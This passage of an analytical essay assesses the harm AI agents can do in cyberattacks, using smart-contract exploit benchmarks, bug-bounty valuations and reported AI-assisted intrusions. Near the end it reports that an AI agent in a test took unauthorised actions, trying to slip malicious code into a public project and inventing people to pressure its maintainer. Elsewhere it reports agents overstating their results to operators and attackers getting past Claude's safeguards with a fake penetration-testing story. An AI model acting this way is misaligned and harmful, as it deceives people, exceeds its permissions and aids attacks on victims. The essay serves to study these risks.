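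Gervais and Zhou reached a similar conclusion with an economic model. They assume that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw A1 can exploit, and estimate that an attacker breaks even when an exploit is worth about $6,000. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. With the most expensive models, an attempt cost $3.59 and succeeded about 54% of the time on vulnerable contracts. Attempts on 1,000 contracts, one of them vulnerable, would cost $3,590 and produce an average of 0.54 exploits, or about $6,600 per exploit.

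In the same model, defenders need exploits worth $60,000 to break even, ten times as much as thieves need. One would expect that gap if a thief keeps everything and a defender earns a 10% reward, as at Makina. An honest searcher would therefore lose money on many contracts that a thief could profit from.

### From simulated revenue to expected loss

To estimate the harm from an agent, one has to include the chance that somebody uses it and gets away with the theft. A simple formula for the extra loss it causes is

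extra expected loss = a × f × s × L − D

where a is the chance that someone tries to rob the contract with an agent, f is the chance that they find the flaw before rivals and defenders do, s is the chance that nobody stops or reverses the theft, and L is the victims' loss if it succeeds. D is the part of this expected loss that would have happened anyway, because people without agents would have robbed the same contract.

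Suppose a contract with a serious flaw holds $1 million, and a theft would cost its users $1.5 million, including cleanup. There is a 20% chance that someone attacks it with an agent, a 50% chance that the attacker finds the flaw first, and a 60% chance that nobody stops them. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $1.5 million, or $90,000. If a human thief would have robbed the contract later in a third of these cases, $30,000 of that loss would have happened anyway. The agent therefore adds $60,000 in expected losses, while the simulated theft would total $1 million. All these numbers are invented, including those in the table.

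| What changes | Expected loss | Would have happened anyway | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $90,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Someone is certain to try | $450,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Defenders stop nine thefts in ten | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| The theft also bankrupts other businesses, for a total loss of $10 million | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| A human thief would always have robbed it | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |

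The last row resembles SCONE-bench, which contains only contracts that people robbed. If an agent had robbed them first, most of the victims would have lost about the same amount, but to a different thief. Agents add harm when they rob contracts that no person would have robbed.

Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, looked at 23,327 contracts that six academic projects had reported as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited only 1.98% of them and taken at most 0.27% of the money at stake. Perez and Livshits explain that most of the money was in a few contracts that nobody could exploit in practice, so the results don't show that thieves ignore 98% of good opportunities. The study also predates AI agents, which make attempts much cheaper.

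Gervais and Zhou ran simulations based on past attacks to estimate an agent's chance of being first. An agent that detected a flaw immediately had an 86% to 89% chance of success, but a week's delay reduced this to between 6% and 21%. The simulations assume that only defenders have the agent, so they show how quickly an opportunity can disappear, but not who would win if thieves and defenders both used agents.

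Total losses could fall if defenders used agents more effectively than thieves did. For example, a project that runs an agent on its own code before launch may fix a flaw that a human thief would have found.

### The thief's gain, the victims' loss and the cost to everyone else

Simulated revenue is an estimate of what the thief gains. The victims' loss can be smaller, as when someone returns the money. At Makina, about 380 ether was still missing after two days, less than a third of what the attack had drained. (That includes the builder's reward, which the victims paid even though the builder was not the original attacker.)

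The loss can also be much larger than the amount stolen. After the theft from Truebit, the project's token lost 99.9% of its value, so its holders lost money that the thief never received. The Defiant's *Truebit Hack Wipes Out TRU in First Major Exploit of 2026* (2026) reports experts' warnings that projects often never fully recover their value after a major breach. The fall in the token's price isn't an exact measure of the damage either, since holders could not all have sold at the old price.

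The harm to society also differs from the amount stolen. When a thief takes a million dollars in ether, the ether still exists, and somebody else now has it. Society loses the time people spend investigating thefts, guarding against them and repairing the damage, and it may lose useful services that people no longer trust. These losses could be worth much less or much more than a million dollars.

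The thief's gain is an even worse measure of harm for most other computer systems. Suppose a gang encrypts a hospital's files and demands $200,000. The hospital refuses to pay, spends $2 million on restoring its systems and postpones 150 operations. Some patients get sicker while they wait, and the gang publishes thousands of medical records. The gang has gained nothing, so a measure based on its revenue would put the harm at zero. The hospital's accounts would show the $2 million, but not the damage to patients' health and privacy. Outages, stolen data and danger to life are the harms people fear from attacks on hospitals, power stations and government offices.

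A spy may not want money. At a real company, a password hash like the one agents took in Zero Energy could give a spy access to years of secret research, and nobody could tell from the hash alone what that research was worth.

### Do bug bounties give a better price?

One alternative is to value a flaw at the bounty a company paid the person who reported it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 flaws from 25 real software systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485. It sets agents three kinds of task: finding a flaw, exploiting one from a description, and repairing one. Companies pay people to report and repair flaws, so only the finding and repairing tasks have a dollar value.

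On BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model was the best at finding flaws, succeeding on 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%), worth a total of $3,720, with up to three attempts per task. It also repaired 90% of the flaws, worth $14,152, and Codex with the smaller o4-mini model repaired 90% too, worth $14,422. Both repair totals are less than half of the largest single bounty, so BountyBench has the same problem with outliers as SCONE-bench.

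Bounties have the clear advantage of covering flaws that bring in no money. In Lunary, a platform for developers who build AI software, any user could delete another user's project because the code didn't check who was making the request. A thief would gain nothing from this, but a customer could lose months of work. The flaw would count for $0 in SCONE-bench, yet the company thought it worth paying to learn about.

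But a bounty is what a company pays for a report of a flaw, so it may not reflect the harm an attack would do. A company may pay little because its budget is small, even if the flaw could ruin its customers. Bounties are also usually meant to be much less than the damage they prevent, because they go to people who report flaws instead of using them. Makina offered 10% of the money to get the rest back. A measure based on bounties would have valued that exploit at about 100 ether, and one based on theft at over 1,000. Neither would have included the damage to Makina's business.

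Bounties are therefore most useful for comparing flaws within one company's programme, where the same people set the prices by the same rules. Adding up bounties across 25 systems gives a rough idea of what an agent could earn as an honest researcher.

### A lower bound on what?

Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million "a concrete lower bound for the economic harm these capabilities could enable". A lower bound is a figure the true value can't fall below, so whether the claim holds depends on which value they mean.

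The simulated total is a sound lower bound on what agents could take in the simulation. The agents did take that much, and because the researchers kept the best result for each contract, more attempts or better tools could only have raised the total. Later models could probably take more from the same contracts.

The amount of money stolen in simulation is not a lower bound on the harm that agents will cause. They would cause at least that much harm only if someone used them on the right contracts, reached the money before anyone else and got away with it, and if the losses wouldn't have happened anyway. If any of these conditions fails completely, the extra harm is zero. A claim about what agents "could enable" avoids this objection by assuming that all the conditions hold, but it then describes only what is possible in favourable circumstances.

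The $4.6 million figure could be far too low even as an estimate of what is possible. In November 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, a trading application, and stole over $120 million, 26 times what the three models together took from the recent contracts. Agents that could have carried out "more than half" of the year's exploits by number may have been able to take only a small share of the money. But an agent that found one flaw like Balancer's would multiply the total.

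Xiao and colleagues also claim that results on smart contracts give a lower bound on the economic impact of agents' cyber capabilities in general. They argue that exploiting smart contracts takes similar skills to exploiting ordinary software, such as following a program's logic and testing its limits. This is plausible, and the financial damage agents could do across all software can't be smaller than the damage they could do to smart contracts alone. But the overall economic impact also includes the attacks that agents help prevent, so it could be positive even if some thieves stole a lot of money.

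The same skills may also earn a thief less outside smart contracts. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, commenting on the study in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025), writes that "a human process is actually a security feature". A smart contract pays out as soon as its rules are met, even if they contain an obvious mistake. At a bank, an employee may question a strange payment, and the bank may be able to cancel it the next day. So an agent could find an equally serious flaw in a bank's software and still steal nothing.

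## What do real attacks with AI agents add?

Attackers have already used AI agents against real banks, though they took customers' personal data, not money. Nobody compared those agents with human hackers under controlled conditions, so the attacks can't show whether the agents or the humans are more skilled. But they can show how much skill was enough to cause harm, which a test can't do because its designers choose the target and decide who, if anyone, defends it.

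### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if a handful means five.

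People chose the targets and built the scaffold, which divided each attack into small jobs for copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and each job looked harmless by itself. Claude mapped the networks, found and exploited vulnerabilities, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. It needed a person's approval before it exploited a vulnerability, used stolen passwords to go further into a network, or decided what data to take.

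Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and pace of the requests, which reached several per second. That pace is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction, but it doesn't show how much of the skill came from Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was about 3 or 4%, assuming the shortest times belong together and so do the longest. But that time included the decision to attack a real organisation, and it doesn't count the work of building the scaffold.

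The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. For example, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. On the Stanford network, ARTEMIS similarly reported a successful login that had never happened.

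The group mostly used freely available penetration testing tools, and its techniques were not especially advanced. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used about as many techniques as groups it rated as medium risk. The campaign stood out because an agent linked the techniques together.

Most of this account relies on Anthropic's own report, which names no victims and includes no technical traces that other investigators could check. The company could also see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic concludes that agents can now do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, which is plausible as a statement about the amount of work. It also concludes that less experienced groups could potentially carry out attacks on this scale, but that needs other evidence, because this group was well funded and professionally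 organised. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI.

### Criminals with commercial AI tools

*Threat Intelligence News* (2026), from Check Point Research, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI tools to abuse login details on 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries, starting on 11 January. The security company Arete concludes in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* that AI makes attacks more efficient at scale but doesn't replace technical skill. That fits the facts, since logging in to 600 devices with other people's passwords takes a lot of time but little skill. We would learn more about the tools from the number of devices on which the criminal tried and failed, but Check Point's summary doesn't include it.

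In a second case, a single operator used AI to attack nine Mexican government agencies. According to Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026), the AI carried out more than 5,000 commands. The count shows how much work the operator delegated, but not how difficult the work was, because an agent can run thousands of commands by repeating a simple check.

### ARTEX

In July 2026, a developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free scaffold for penetration testing. The operator gives it a target and a goal in plain language, and it divides the work among several agents. It runs on a model that the operator supplies, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version still circulate.

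The FBI issued a warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that various attackers had used it around the world since at least August, and that some went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access, such as administrator rights, in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that these were the fastest cases, not the average. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. The difference is probably due more to the real victims' weak defences than to ARTEX's capabilities.

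iAfrica (2026), a news site, gives figures for four campaigns that used ARTEX. Shivam (2026), in *ARTEX explained*, describes a fifth, the theft of certificates that let people distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Reported breaches | Reported haul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise | Over 2,250 | At least 162 | Not given |
| South Korean banks | Three named banks | Not given | Data on about 67,000 people |
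| South Korean gang | Over 90 | Not given | About 8.2 million records |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Over 200 | At least nine | Not given |
| Sellers of app certificates | 10 | Not given | Over 300 certificates |

ConnectWise supplies software to firms that manage other companies' computers. In October, attackers used compromised application logins to try to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 environments. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customer environments. But Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI statement that describes only "attempted authentication", and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) also stresses that the figure counts attempts.

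The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, or about 7% of those the attackers tried. The true share could be higher, because Huntress can count only the breaches it knows about. It is also unclear how much ARTEX contributed. The attackers already had logins from a supplier that the customers trusted, and ordinary automation might have been enough to try the same kind of login 2,250 times.

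A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code agents against the South Korean banks Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. According to IBTimes Australia, the victims lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Police also arrested seven people suspected of attacking over 90 other organisations, mostly with ARTEX. If the police are right, the seven stole an average of about 90,000 records per organisation, but how skilled they were and how much they helped the agents are unknown.

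Reports differ on how many organisations Vapor Panda compromised. iAfrica reports that the security company CrowdStrike found at least nine compromised organisations among more than 200 targets. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), also citing CrowdStrike, reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The two figures may cover different periods, or one writer may have used "breach" for any attack. The success rate is either under 5% or far higher, so it would be unwise to base an argument on this case.

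### Inside the attackers' records

The best view of how people and agents divided the work comes from databases that some attackers mistakenly left open. According to Shivam, Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel, and ten of them had open databases containing the operators' instructions and a record of what the agents did.

In the certificate theft, the operator mostly left the agents alone, checking progress and changing priorities from time to time. The agents got in through weaknesses such as fixed administrator passwords and services that required no login. They stole more than 300 certificates with their passwords, but only three passed Check Point's validation checks, so judging the attack by the total would overestimate the usable haul about a hundredfold. Some of the others may have worked when the agents stole them and later expired or been cancelled.

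Amazon's decoy systems, which exist to attract attackers, recorded agents stealing login keys for commercial AI models. The thieves used the keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, so the victims bore much of the cost. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agents were running in ARTEX, and that it also could not verify what they claimed to have achieved on other systems. When agents exaggerate their results to their operators, investigators find the same exaggerations in the records.

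### How much skill did these attacks take?

The UK's NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency found that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed, but that none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave attackers no capability a typical attacker lacked. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the usual weaknesses, including default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

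The attackers' choice of model supports the NCSC's view. The FBI found that models from DeepSeek's Flash family were by far the most common on ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. These models were cheap and capable enough, and they showed no visible resistance when the operator described an attack as a penetration test. Attackers who needed the skill Mythos Preview showed with browser exploits would not have settled for them.

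The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. This is plausible, but the known cases don't firmly establish it. Groups linked to China, which presumably had skilled people, ran two of the five campaigns in the table, and the records rarely show how skilled the other attackers were. The evidence is stronger that the agents did a lot of damage with techniques that a competent professional would consider routine.

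### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In late November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits, detected an attempt to get into its systems. It took several online services down as a precaution. One was the service for Universal Credit, a benefit that 8.4 million people were receiving in August. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that the Universal Credit platform returned on 2 December, but people making new claims still couldn't prove their identity online.

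The evidence that AI was involved is thin. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack enabled by AI tools, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. He may have had better evidence than he could reveal, but ordinary attack software is also fast. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) points out that the government has not named the attackers, the tools or the methods. We therefore can't say what the AI did and what people did.

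It is also unclear whether the attackers obtained any information. The department's statement, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, says there is no evidence that customers' data was lost, but that investigators are still trying to establish whether anyone accessed or removed information. Regular payments continued, at about 2.5 million a day.

The attack did harm even if the attackers took nothing. The DWP brought in 600 extra staff to answer its telephones, and people who needed to make a claim or report a change had to call or visit an office. The department had not estimated the cost by 3 December, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The shutdown probably prevented something worse, but it also caused most of the disruption the public noticed. An attacker can therefore do a good deal of harm to a service like this without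 finishing the attack, as long as the defenders can't be sure it has failed.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Two incidents in July 2026 began as tests. In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that agents can get into a real company without a criminal directing them.

The second occurred during AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

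AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the tests within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake, the open internet access and the missing filters make the incident a poor guide to how often agents behave like this. But it shows that an ordinary precaution, having a person read code before accepting it, can stop a very capable model. AISI warns that in several cases human vigilance was almost the only obstacle.

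### Cheap attacks on weak targets

If the reported figures are right, the ConnectWise attackers got into roughly 7% of the environments they tried, and the espionage group got into perhaps one organisation in six. These success rates would be poor scores on most benchmarks. The attackers could tolerate the failures because they had many targets and needed to get into only some of them.

The table compares two hypothetical attackers. One runs a cheap agent against firms with weak protection, while the other runs an expert-level agent against firms with good security teams.

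| | Cheap agent | Expert-level agent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms attacked | 10,000 | 10 |
| Cost per attempt | $2 | $400 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 10% |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Expected breaches | 100 | 1 |
| Cost per breach | $200 | $4,000 |

The cheap agent fails 99% of the time but still produces breaches at a twentieth of the price. It could be less dangerous if the ten well-defended firms run power grids, where one breach could do more damage than a hundred breaches of small shops. For crimes that depend on volume, such as stealing personal data, the cheap agent is the bigger problem, and making it cheaper might matter more than making it more skilled.

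A high test score can likewise overstate the danger. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, but the model is of limited use to a criminal who can't get it without its safeguards, has no way into the victim's network, or faces a security team that responds to alerts.

Each of these obstacles has gaps. The espionage group got past Claude's safeguards with a cover story, and the attacker in South Korea also used Claude Code. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of access to AI models. Monitoring by the developer worked better in the espionage case, since Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but only after the group had broken into several organisations. Safeguards do seem to affect which models attackers prefer, since the FBI gives the lack of them as one reason DeepSeek's models are popular.

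ARTEX sends a lot of traffic that can set off alarms, which gives defenders an advantage. But the FBI warns that its speed leaves little time to respond, so an alarm read the next morning may be useless against an intruder who needs three hours. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and setting up decoys that no legitimate user would touch. Both slow an agent down even when nobody is on duty, and a decoy can also waste the agent's budget.

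These measures work best against attackers who rely on many cheap attempts. If rate limits and decoys raised the cheap agent's cost per attempt in the table from $2 to $20 and halved its chance of success, its cost per breach would rise from $200 to $4,000, the same as for the expert-level agent. Many criminals would then look for easier victims, which would protect the firm that took the measures but not necessarily other firms.

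### What the record leaves out

All these cases became public because somebody noticed an attack, linked it to AI and decided to disclose it. For most attacks that use AI, at least one of those steps probably doesn't happen.

Failed attacks are the easiest to miss. If an agent tries 10,000 firms and gets into 100, the victims may report 60 break-ins, while hardly anyone reports the 9,900 failed attempts. Someone who reads only those 60 reports would think the agent always succeeds, when its success rate is 1%. The ConnectWise figures are unusually useful because they include attempts, but the counts of attempts and break-ins may both be incomplete.

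Successful attacks also go unrecorded, especially stealthy ones. Suppose attackers carry out 100 noisy intrusions and 100 stealthy ones with agents, and defenders detect 80% of the noisy ones and 20% of the stealthy ones. The record will contain 80 noisy intrusions and only 20 stealthy ones. Someone relying on it would conclude that agents are usually clumsy, although half of the intrusions were stealthy. The lack of a published case in which an agent used expert-level skill against a well-defended company is therefore only weak evidence that no such attack has happened.

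The NCSC's annual figures give some idea of how many attacks go unreported. *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (ITPro, 2026) says that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. Over the same period, its Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. The two numbers count different things, and some of the suspected compromises must have been false alarms, but most of the real ones probably went unreported. The figures also end just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November.

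Investigators of a confirmed break-in often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. A command looks the same to security software whether a person or an agent sent it. In *AI Security 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos describes one case as unusual because the attackers had left their AI development tools on a device Sophos could examine. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove.

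Investigators can also wrongly attribute attacks to AI. After months of publicity about ARTEX, they may suspect AI whenever an attack is fast, and some of the NCSC's "marked rise" could come from people looking harder. Security companies that sell protection against AI also have a reason to find it. Counts of attack software don't solve the problem, because the roughly 1,600 ARTEX control panels that researchers found on the open internet include an unknown number that belong to legitimate testers and leave out those behind firewalls.

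Proof that an attacker used an agent also doesn't show how much difference the agent made. As in the expected-loss formula for smart contracts, the extra harm depends on what the attacker would have done without the agent. Storm-0940 might have tried the same 2,250 customers with an ordinary program. Without an agent, the seven suspects in South Korea might have managed to attack only ten organisations, or none.

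Each source of evidence also misses some attackers. Anthropic sees only those who use Claude, and Check Point's ten open databases came from operators careless enough to expose them. Decoy systems such as Amazon's come closer to a fair sample of attempts, because they record an attack whether or not it would have succeeded on a real target. But they mostly catch attackers who search widely, and a spy who targets one ministry may never touch them.
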